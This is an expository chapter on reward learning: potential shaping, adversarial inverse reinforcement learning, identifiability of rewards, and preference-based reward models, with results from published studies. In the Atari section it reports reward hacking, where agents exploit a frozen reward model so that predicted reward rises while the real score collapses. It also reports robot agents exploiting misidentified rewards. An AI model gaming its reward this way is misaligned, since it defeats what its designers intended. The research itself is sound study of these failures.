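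Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Shaping can speed up learning by letting a designer reward progress early. It is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because a demonstrator behaves the same way under the original reward and the shaped one. The three undetermined numbers in the mug example are the potentials of its three states.

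### A rerouted road

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) use a three-state example in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show how a shaped reward can mislead an agent. Suppose a courier can leave a depot by the left exit, which leads to a customer, or the right exit, which leads to a muddy field. From either place, the only road goes back to the depot. The true reward is 1 for each step at the customer, −1 for each step in the field and 0 at the depot.

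If the customer has a potential of 1, the field −1 and the depot 0, shaping with γ = 0.9 moves all of the reward from the places to the exits.

| | Depot, left exit | Depot, right exit | Customer | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Shaped reward | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, always taking the left exit has a return of 4.74 and always taking the right exit has a return of −4.74. Then roadworks swap the two roads, so the left exit leads to the field. Under the true reward, the right exit is now better, but the shaped reward still gives 0.9 for the left one. A courier trained on the shaped reward drives into the mud on every trip, for a true return of −4.74.

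The problem arises because the reward infers the courier's next location from the exit it takes. If the reward model received the next location as an input, the shaping term would be −0.9 for any drive to the field, whichever exit the courier took, and shaping would be as harmless as before. A reward r(s, a) doesn't receive the next state, so it can include the shaping term only by building in the old road map. A reward r(s) can't include a bonus for the left exit, because the courier is at the depot whichever exit it takes.

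### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The method that Fu and colleagues propose, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), trains a policy against a second network called the discriminator. For each step of behaviour, the discriminator estimates the probability D that the step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. Training repeats four operations:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
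2. Train the discriminator to distinguish these from the demonstrator's states and actions.
3. Give each recorded step a reward of log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on these rewards with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The discriminator has a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here f is the function to be learned, and π(a | s) is the known probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. With this form, the reward in the third operation is f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second term averages to the entropy of the policy's choice. The policy is therefore an entropy-regularised agent with reward f and λ = 1, like the demonstrators in Cao and colleagues' test for state-only rewards.

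If training succeeds, the policy behaves exactly like the demonstrator and the discriminator can do no better than D = 1/2 everywhere. That requires exp(f(s, a)) to equal the demonstrator's probability of taking action a, which we write as π_E(a | s), so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, this logarithm is the advantage, including future entropy bonuses. Even the best action has an advantage slightly below zero here, because the demonstrator takes it with probability below 1.

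*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), an earlier method, uses a discriminator without this special form. Its discriminator also outputs 1/2 everywhere at the end of training, but it has no f to extract, so GAIL yields a policy and no reusable reward.

In the depot example, the demonstrator would take the left exit 86% of the time. The learned f would be −0.15 for the left exit, −1.95 for the right exit, and 0 at the customer and in the field, which each allow only one action. After the roadworks, a new courier trained on f would also take the left exit 86% of the time.

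The same thing happens in any environment. Take log π_E as the reward and suppose that every state has a value of 0. The formula for the value of an entropy-regularised agent then gives

V(s) = log Σ exp(log π_E(a | s) + γ × 0) = log Σ π_E(a | s) = log 1 = 0,

where the sums run over actions. The supposition is therefore consistent, and the agent takes each action with the demonstrator's probability. The dynamics don't appear in the calculation. A reward equal to the advantage makes an agent repeat the demonstrator's choices wherever it is, so it transfers no better than a copy of the demonstrator's policy.

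### Splitting off the shaping term

Making f depend on the state alone would not solve this, because f has to match log π_E(a | s), which differs between actions. Fu and colleagues instead build f from two learned functions of the state:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The action now affects f only through the next state. The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can represent any shaping the discriminator requires. When training ends, the designer discards h and trains new agents on g.

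Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the demonstrator's value function. Setting f equal to the advantage and rearranging gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s') − h(s')].

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the next state, so V − h must be the same for all states that can follow s. Fu and colleagues call two states *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their *decomposability condition* requires every state to be linked to every other. Under this condition, V − h is the same for all states, so g equals the true reward plus a constant.

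### What the theorems assume

A learned reward is *disentangled* if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about when this happens.

Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, that the dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition, and that inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward r'(s) that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. Under these assumptions, r' is disentangled for all dynamics. To prove this, Fu and colleagues show that r' can differ from r only by a shaping term, which is γ times the expected potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Neither reward depends on the action, so the shaping term can't either, and every action in a given state must lead to the same expected potential. They conclude from the links between states that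 the potential is constant, so r' is r plus a constant.

Theorem 5.2 is the converse. If a reward is disentangled for all dynamics, it must depend only on the state. The proof uses the example on which the depot example is based. An environment where all actions have the same effect also illustrates the result. With a true reward r(s), an entropy-regularised agent there chooses evenly between its actions, but a reward that differs between actions makes it choose unevenly.

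The theorem also rules out rewards that depend on the next state, which seems too strong. Shaping that uses the state the agent actually reaches leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, so r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is disentangled too.

Both theorems assume that the true reward depends only on the state. Theorem 5.2 would be false without this assumption, which appears in the appendix but not in the theorem's wording. For example, if an owner wants a penalty for every throw, a reward with exactly this penalty is disentangled for all dynamics, yet it depends on the action. The theorems therefore can't justify leaving out actions when the intended objective includes them.

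Leaving actions out of the reward can make transfer worse when the demonstrator cares about the actions themselves. The demonstrator in the earlier example carries 90% of parcels because throwing looks rude, in a place where throws break 2% of them. A learner restricted to r(s) fits this behaviour by giving delivered parcels 12.2 more reward per step than broken ones. If a mat is added so that throws never break anything, a courier trained on that reward throws half its parcels. On a stone doorstep where throws break 20%, it throws about one in 3.5 billion. The demonstrator would throw one in ten in both places.

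### Random tasks, a maze and a disabled ant

To test AIRL, Fu and colleagues trained an expert on a true reward and gave the learner the expert's demonstrations but not the reward. Their smallest tasks had 16 states, four actions and random dynamics, with a reward of 1 for any action taken in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when it learned a state-only reward, but recovered a shaped advantage when it learned a state-action reward. They then changed the dynamics and trained new agents on the learned rewards. Agents trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the state-action reward did only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

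The next task was a small maze in which a moving point had to reach a goal. It had to go around the left side of a wall in the training maze and the right side in the test maze. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards that included actions encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

In the third task, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, learned to run forwards, and then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, against 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. The alternatives didn't move forwards, and the policy GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −58.8.

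So the state-only reward was useful, but training on it achieved well under half the score of training on the true reward. Omitting actions made little difference for GAN-GCL, which applies the discriminator to whole trajectories instead of single steps. It scored −43.4 on the disabled ant with a state-only reward and −44.8 with a state-action reward, and it had already learned poorly in the original environment. In AIRL, g was also restricted to a linear function of its inputs, which may have helped the reward transfer.

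When the environment stayed the same, including actions gave better results. Each method received 50 demonstrations, and the scores are again averages over five runs.

| Task | Expert | AIRL, state-action reward | AIRL, state-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 |

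The state-only version scored lower on all four tasks. The gap was modest on the first three, but on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state-only version scored less than half as much as the other. Fu and colleagues don't explain this. The result is a little surprising, because h still gives the discriminator information about where actions lead.

### When a state-only reward is unique

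The depot example doesn't satisfy the decomposability condition. The customer and the field are linked because the depot leads to both, but the depot is linked to neither, because no state leads both to the depot and to somewhere else. The courier is at the depot on every other step. Adding 0.9 to the reward at the depot and subtracting 1 from the reward at the other two places leaves every policy's return from the depot unchanged, because each gain of 0.9 is followed one step later by a loss of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. Rewards of 0.9, 0 and −2 for the depot, the customer and the field therefore fit the demonstrations exactly as well as the true rewards of 0, 1 and −1.

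The altered rewards still work after the roadworks, but they fail if the courier gains the ability to wait. Under the true reward, the courier should drive to the customer and stay there, for a return of 9. Under the altered reward, staying at the depot forever gives a return of 9 and staying with the customer gives only 0.9, so the courier never leaves. Even a state-only reward can therefore depend on the environment where the learner found it. If the demonstrator had been able to wait at the depot, all three places would have been linked and the ambiguity would have disappeared.

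Cao and colleagues point out that the condition doesn't state precisely what role the choice of action plays, and on some readings it is too weak. In an environment with only one action, after which any state may follow at random, all states are linked. But the demonstrator never makes a choice, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward. In the proof of Theorem 5.1, every action leads to the same *expected* potential. This means that all possible next states have the same potential if the dynamics are deterministic, but not necessarily if they are random, because high and low potentials can average out.

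Their Corollary 3 gives the exact condition. Suppose some state-only reward explains an entropy-regularised demonstrator's policy, which their existence test can check. That reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the states cannot be given unequal scores such that, in every state, all actions lead to the same expected score. If the dynamics are deterministic, this means that all states must be linked through different choices of action. The condition takes the same form under random dynamics if each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

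The mug kitchen meets the exact condition. From the table, waiting gives the table's score, carrying gives the sink's, and tossing gives, on average, 80% of the sink's plus 20% of the score for pieces. These are equal only if all three scores are equal. How often an entropy-regularised demonstrator tosses the mug shows whether the reward for a smashed mug is 0 or −10, which can't be learned from a demonstrator who always carries it. With λ = 1, the entropy-regularised demonstrator would carry the mug about six times for every toss if the reward is 0, and about 400 million times if it is −10.

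The reward is unique in principle, but nobody could distinguish −10 from −20 this way in practice, because neither demonstrator would toss a mug in a lifetime.

The result also depends on how people make mistakes. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that demonstrations determine a reward up to potential shaping specifically because of the entropy bonus. More ambiguity can remain with other kinds of regularisation, or when the demonstrator must respect safety constraints.

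A more recent proposal is simpler to state. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, average the next-state probabilities over the demonstrator's actions, which gives a single table P with one row per state. They claim that, as the discount factor approaches 1, a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics exactly when

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

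where |S| is the number of states and I is the identity matrix. This can't be enough as it stands. The depot has three states and P − I has rank 2, so it meets the condition. Yet with a discount factor close to 1, rewards of 1, 0 and −2 fit the same demonstrations as 0, 1 and −1, and they still keep the courier at the depot once it can wait. Averaging over actions discards the comparisons between actions, which are the only evidence of what the demonstrator prefers.

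Zhang and colleagues also prove that a large table of randomly drawn probabilities almost always meets their condition, even with a limited number of obstacles. They infer that when AIRL transfers badly, the training algorithm is the cause. The table for a real maze differs greatly from a random one, because a robot can move only to neighbouring positions, so nearly all the entries are zero.

Their experiments are useful even if the condition is wrong. They learned the reward with PPO, an algorithm that trains only on the current policy's behaviour, and then trained new agents on that reward with SAC, which also reuses old experience. Across three changes of maze and two changes to the ant's legs, these agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. When they used SAC to learn the reward as well, the new agents performed poorly. Some earlier failures of transfer may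 therefore have had little to do with the reward's inputs.

### Demonstrations from a second environment

A designer who can collect more varied demonstrations doesn't have to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose a demonstrator took the left exit from the depot 86% of the time before the roadworks and 27% of the time afterwards. Let u be how much more reward they get for the left exit itself than for the right one, and let w be how much more they get at the customer than in the field. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator with λ = 1, the logarithm of the odds of going left is

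- before the roadworks: u + 0.9w = 1.8
- after the roadworks: u − 0.9w = −1.0

The solution is u = 0.4 and w = 1.56. This demonstrator cares mainly about reaching the customer but also slightly prefers the left exit. The first equation alone would fit a demonstrator who cares only about the exit (u = 1.8, w = 0) or only about the destination (u = 0, w = 2).

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two demonstrators have the same reward r(s, a) but act under different dynamics or with different discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the two settings differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this condition. The settings differ enough if a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics and discount factors has rank 2|S| −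 1. Estimated dynamics can give a misleading rank, so the paper also derives a safety margin that depends on the size of the estimation error.

In their tests, 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions all had the required rank of 35. Another test used a grid of 100 squares with a reward that depended on the action. In one version, the agent moved to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time instead of taking the chosen action, and in the other it did so 20% of the time. Demonstrations from the two versions together were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as were demonstrations from a single version by two experts with different discount factors.

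When two experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the rank condition is the same as the one in Cao and colleagues' Corollary 3. A designer can therefore watch one demonstrator and assume that the reward depends only on the state, or drop that assumption and also watch a second demonstrator who plans further ahead. Both approaches require the same variety in the actions' effects. The second also assumes that both demonstrators want the same thing, which may be hard to check.

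Some parts of a reward can't be learned from any number of demonstrators. If the weather changes independently of what the courier does, its behaviour can't show whether its owner likes sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward is never identifiable when the state includes such a variable, but they also show that this is often harmless. In a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations under four wind distributions didn't determine the reward, but they were enough to train an optimal agent for other wind distributions. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, demonstrations from two markets with mild random shocks were enough for a third market with far larger shocks.

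*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a stricter requirement, that the learner must recover the true reward up to a constant. The two results are compatible because the stricter one covers transfer to arbitrary new dynamics and constraints, while Rolland and colleagues consider one particular new environment. Suppose a timer controls the lights in a building. A learned reward can give any score to the lights being on without changing how a courier behaves. If the courier later gets access to the switch, that score can affect what the courier does.

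### Keeping the action but hiding where it leads

Another approach keeps the action as an input but tries to remove what it reveals about the next state. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) describes a version called DARL. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and the discriminator receives only the two codes. A third network is trained to predict the next state from the codes, and the encoders are penalised more when its predictions are more accurate. If the codes don't reveal which state an action leads to, the discriminator can't build the original environment's dynamics into the reward.

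DARL also addresses a second obstacle to reuse, which is that the discriminator gradually becomes worse at recognising clumsy behaviour. This happens because late in training it is trained to distinguish the demonstrator from an already skilled policy. In an experiment on Half-Cheetah, Luo and colleagues found that GAIL's final discriminator rewarded poor behaviour more than good behaviour. That is a serious problem for a new agent, which starts out clumsy. DARL saves a copy of the discriminator every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the copies. Fu and colleagues had tried to reduce the same problem by training the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

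To test transfer, Luo and colleagues learned rewards under normal gravity and then trained new agents under 20 other strengths of gravity. After each update to an agent, they checked whether the agent had improved under both the learned reward and the true reward, or under neither. The table gives the share of updates for which this was true.

| Task | DARL | AIRL, state-only reward | AIRL, state-action reward |
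|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

A reward unrelated to the true one would agree with it about half the time. State-only AIRL did better than state-action AIRL on three tasks and again did worse on Half-Cheetah, but its rate of agreement was never far above one half. Agents trained on DARL's reward earned nearly as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on the other learned rewards failed to learn the tasks.

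DARL differs from AIRL in both hiding the next state and averaging over many discriminators, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the next state. A separate test on Half-Cheetah isolates it by removing the penalty on the encoders. Without the penalty, new agents could still learn under normal gravity but learned nothing once gravity changed.

The penalty needs careful tuning, however. The present state usually predicts the next one well, so codes that revealed nothing about the next state would reveal little about the present one. Luo and colleagues found that too strong a penalty removed information the reward needed. They could detect this because they had the true reward for comparison, which a designer with only demonstrations would lack.

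Demonstrations from one environment can't show whether the demonstrator at the depot cares about the left exit or about the customer, so any method that picks one must have some other basis for doing so. This applies to DARL too, although Luo and colleagues present it as free of assumptions about the true reward. Its penalty would presumably favour a reward for reaching the customer, because the choice of exit reveals the next place. That guess is correct for most deliveries, but it would be wrong if the demonstrator was avoiding the right-hand exit because it passes a school.

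## Learning from human comparisons when actions are left out

Comparisons provide evidence about a wider range of situations than demonstrations do, because people can compare clips of behaviour that no demonstrator would show, such as a courier driving into the mud. But a person only indicates which clip is better, not why, so the fitting procedure has to attribute the preference to inputs that the reward model receives.

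### Atari games judged from the screen

For nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues gave their reward model only the screen, as a stack of four small greyscale images spanning about a fifth of a second. They covered the score with a black patch so that the model couldn't use it to predict the reward.

Each clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. The largest experiments used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps of play. These clips covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons by checking which clip had earned more reward in the game. In the others, contractors with no background in reinforcement learning compared the clips and were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

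With only a few thousand comparisons, a network that works from images can easily fit accidental details of the clips. Ibarz and colleagues held back 37% of the comparisons to check for this. Whenever the error on these was more than 50% above the error on the rest, they increased the penalty on large network weights. They also penalised large rewards, added noise to the images and switched off random parts of the network during training.

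The model estimates the reward that follows an action from the observation before it. Suppose the ball in Pong is about to reach the agent's paddle. The model doesn't receive the move that determines whether the agent returns the ball, so its best possible estimate for that step is an average over the moves the agent tends to make. But the comparisons only constrain the total reward for a whole clip, so the model can instead assign the reward for a return to the next observation, in which the ball is already moving away. The agent then gets the reward one step late, which reduces its value by 1% at the discount factor of 0.99 that Ibarz and colleagues used. A clip lacks evidence of a return only when the return happens on its last step.

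Ibarz and colleagues tried giving the action to the reward model and report that it didn't improve performance, but they give no scores. All their published results come from models without actions, so nobody can use those results to measure the effect of leaving actions out. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because Atari games award points for events on the screen, not for pressing buttons. The finding suggests that a reward model can do without actions when the objective is about visible events, but it can't show what is lost by omitting them when people care about the act itself.

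### Good play and good scores

Ibarz and colleagues checked the learned rewards against each game's own rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. When a program had made the comparisons, the two agreed reasonably well in most games. With human comparisons, they agreed in Enduro, a driving game, but not in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge or Pong. In Q*bert, the human comparisons missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but this hardly mattered over longer stretches.

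Random mistakes explain part of the disagreement, since the contractors' answers were wrong 5% to 10% of the time. But the contractors also seem to have wanted something other than points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Dropping the ball was then sometimes worthwhile for the agent, because play restarted with an easy hit.

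A reward based only on observations could have expressed the score in all three games, so the missing actions did not cause the problem. The contractors had instructions to judge outcomes, but they apparently rewarded what looked like good play.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when people stop giving feedback, by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model overrated, a failure called *reward hacking*. When feedback continued during training, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no persistent reward hacking.

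### Learning from ranked videos

Leaving out actions also lets a designer use more kinds of data, since a video of someone playing a game doesn't usually include the button presses. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which needs only recordings ranked from worst to best. T-REX takes short excerpts from two recordings and fits an observation-only reward so that the excerpt from the higher-ranked recording gets the higher total reward. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as the Atari work.

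Because the reward is learned from what makes some recordings better than others, an agent trained on it can surpass them all. Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, with 12 mediocre recordings for each. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout and 32,346 against 800 in Q*bert. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 against 13,235. In Pong its average score was −2 against −6, but the learned reward favoured long games in which neither side gained much of a lead.

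GAIL, the imitation method from the previous section, received the demonstrator's actions and did worse than the average recording in seven of the eight games. But GAIL is designed to imitate the recordings, while T-REX is designed to improve on them, so this result isn't evidence against using actions.

In their experiments with simulated robots, Brown and colleagues still included actions in the reward used to train the agent. The learned part depended only on observations, but they added a hand-written penalty on the forces in the robot's joints. They call this a standard safety measure in robotics, and they checked that the penalty alone didn't make the robots run. This approach is sensible when the designer already knows how to score the action. The recordings supply the part of the objective that is hard to write down, and the learned reward can't pick up accidental patterns in the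 actions.

### Inputs that happen to match the labels

Accidental patterns in the data can ruin a learned reward even when the data are plentiful. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. A program compared recordings by their true rewards and produced 52,326 comparisons for each task. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and then used the model to train an agent.

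| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the successful agent trained on the true reward, so poor training doesn't explain the failures.

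In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and a penalty for effort, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. In the recordings, reward was slightly higher when the joints moved fast, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The spinning arm moved faster than any arm in the recordings, and the small weight then produced a large predicted reward. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, and it fell almost in proportion to how many they left in.

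The reward models in this study always received the action, so it includes no direct comparison with models that didn't. But some of the wrong weights were on actions. Reacher's true reward penalises the force at both joints, while the learned reward penalised it at one joint and rewarded it at the other. In itch scratching, the model gave positive weight to commands for the last two joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in circles.

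A reward model without actions couldn't have learned these particular weights. It also couldn't have learned the effort penalty directly, and it could still have rewarded spinning by using the joint speeds. The result therefore supports removing inputs unrelated to the objective, and the action may or may not be one of them.

Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the main mistake involved an input that the model needed. Suppose y is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, and is negative when the spoon is behind the mouth. A sensible reward is −|y|, which is highest at the mouth. In nearly all the recordings the spoon stays in front of the face, where −|y| and −y are equal. But when the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|y| is −20 and −y is +20. The learned reward resembled −y, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even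 past it.

### A feeding robot whose reward model can't see the food

Missing inputs can do as much damage as irrelevant ones. In another experiment on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward model. The trained agent succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had all the relevant inputs, but only 4.0% of the time without the food information. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

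The agent could succeed without this information. When Tien and colleagues gave an agent the same limited view but trained it on the true reward, it succeeded 99.0% of the time. An agent can learn to hold the spoon steady without detecting spills, as long as its reward falls when food spills. The learned reward couldn't detect spills, even though the human comparisons depended on where the food went.

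The reward model still received the commands for all seven joints of the arm, but they didn't make up for the missing information about the food. It gave extra weight to the spoon's distance from the mouth, a joint angle, and two of the commands. Tien and colleagues say that the joint angle has no bearing on the true reward. They say the same of the commands, which isn't quite right because their formula for the true reward includes a small effort penalty, but that penalty has nothing to do with spilled food.

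The size of the effect is uncertain because results for this task varied widely. The agent in the table reached only 60.3%, although its reward model also had all the relevant inputs, and an agent trained with a reward model fitted to 780 comparisons reached 5.7%. But the direction of the effect is expected. If people prefer clips in which the food reaches the mouth, and the model can't distinguish these from clips with an empty spoon, it has to fit the preferences using other features.

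A reward model may fail to learn the objective even when its inputs contain all the necessary information. In itch scratching, success requires touching the right place, moving between touches and not pressing too hard. These conditions could be computed from the model's inputs, but the model did not learn them, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. A designer who can compute the relevant event may do better to supply it as an input than to rely on the network to learn it from actions and positions.

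### Why high accuracy was misleading

The accuracy figures in the table come from new recordings, so the models had not simply memorised their training data. But Tien and colleagues made the new recordings the same way as the old ones, by running an expert agent and replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. None of these recordings showed an arm spinning at full speed, and few if any showed a spoon behind someone's head, so a reward of −y and a reward of −|y| can get the same accuracy on this test.

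Training an agent on the reward leads to behavior outside the range of the recordings used to test that reward. The agent searches for whatever scores highest, so a mistake that affects almost none of the recordings can determine how the agent behaves.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons wasn't a reliable way to choose between reward models. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. When Tien and colleagues added random errors to the feeding comparisons, the learned reward was closer to the true reward on the recordings than one learned from perfect comparisons, but further from it on the behaviour that agents produced during training.

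A more useful test is to train an agent, then check whether the learned reward ranks that agent above one known to be good. This would have revealed the problem in all three tasks. But it requires a good agent for comparison, or a person who can recognise bad behaviour in the new recordings.

Ibarz and colleagues' remedy was to keep collecting comparisons during training. Tien and colleagues tried something similar, adding comparisons that involved ten new recordings in each of 50 rounds. The reward still had a low error on test comparisons, but the agent performed poorly. So continued feedback may help, as it did in the Atari games, but it doesn't always.

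### Judging clips by regret

In most of these experiments, a program chose the clip with the higher total reward, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes people do. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people usually judge clips by something other than total reward.

Suppose a courier is five steps from a door and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives, without discounting. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each half the time, but most people would surely choose the clip where the courier approaches the door.

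Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. The regret of a clip is the sum of the advantages of its actions under the optimal policy, with the sign reversed:

regret = −Σ A*(s, a)

Here A*(s, a) is that advantage. In the example, a step towards the door has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because it uses up one step and the courier needs another to undo it. The regrets of the two clips are therefore 0 and 4. Knox and colleagues replace total reward with negative regret in the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula then predicts that about 98% of answers will favour approaching the door.

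To test this on people, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. They taught participants the rules and expressed rewards as money, such as $50 for reaching the destination and a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted people's answers better than the total-reward model, but neither predicted them well. The average penalty per answer was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These penalties are roughly equivalent to giving the answers people chose a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

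With fewer than about 100 comparisons, the rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned with the total-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour. These results came after Knox and colleagues had collected an extra batch of comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, which had performed worse than random behaviour without them.

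### Two actions with advantages of 0 and −2

If people compare clips by regret but the model is fitted as if they compared total reward, fitting searches for a function whose sum over a clip matches the sum of advantages. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the learned function then approximates the advantage, even though it is called a reward. A model can represent the advantage exactly if it receives both the state and the action, but generally not if it receives only the state.

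At five steps from the door, the model would have to output 0 for a step towards the door and −2 for a step away. But r(s) assigns only one number to that position. If a person compares two one-step clips that start there, the regret model predicts that 88% of answers will favour the step towards the door, while r(s) predicts 50%, whatever the number is.

Scoring the position after the step doesn't solve the problem. A step towards the door from five steps away and a step away from the door from three steps away both end four steps from it. The model gives both the same score, although their advantages are 0 and −2.

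The same problem can occur with longer clips. One clip shows the courier moving from five steps away to four and then three, and another shows the same positions in reverse order. If r(s) scores all three positions, it gives both clips the same total, even though the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4.

The model may not need the action to tell these clips apart. A reward that depends on successive positions can give 0 for getting closer and −2 for getting further away. A stack of frames that shows which way the courier is moving would also work. The Atari reward model received four frames at a time, so it could have learned something like the advantage for any move whose effect quickly showed up on the screen.

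The human data show that people care about where a clip is heading, and successive states contain that information. The data don't show whether people judge actions apart from their visible effects, because the delivery game had no randomness. In such a game, a clip's regret depends only on its total reward and on how good the situation was at the start and end.

### Lucky throws

The two possibilities predict different answers when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose throwing a parcel breaks it 20% of the time, and a clip shows a throw that happens to succeed. Throwing has an advantage of −1.8, as it did for the mug, so someone who judges the decision should prefer a clip of carrying about 86% of the time. Someone who judges the outcome should be indifferent, because both clips end with an intact parcel at the door. A reward on states, or on successive states, can fit the answers of the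 person who judges the outcome but not those of the person who judges the decision. Intermediate frames could help if throwing and carrying look different on the way to the door, but in the one-step version only the action distinguishes them.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can give either kind of answer, and that training or interface design can influence which one they give. If so, the Atari instruction to judge only the visible outcome suited a reward model without actions. Under that instruction, a lucky throw scores as high as carrying the parcel, and a broken parcel scores low. An agent trained on these scores still learns to avoid throwing, because some of its own throws break parcels. If annotators penalise lucky throws too, a model without actions has to fit the penalty to some other feature of those clips.

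Comparing only outcomes can lose information when people answer very consistently. In an example from the 2022 paper, a safe choice always gives 0, while a risky one gives either a loss of 10 or a win, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Yet in both cases, someone who never makes a mistake would rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the comparisons wouldn't show which choice is better. A person who judged decisions would rank the choices differently in the two cases. Occasional mistakes also help under the total-reward model, because their frequency shows how far apart two outcomes are in reward.

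### Using an advantage as a reward

A model that receives actions and learns the advantage exactly is still useful in the original environment, because an agent trained on it gets the most reward by always choosing the best action. The agent can also learn quickly, because the reward for each step already reflects the long-term consequences. In 100 small simulated environments, Knox and colleagues found that agents learned faster from an approximate advantage than from the true reward. However, an advantage used as a reward tends to fail when the dynamics change, for the same reason that a demonstrator's advantage transfers badly.

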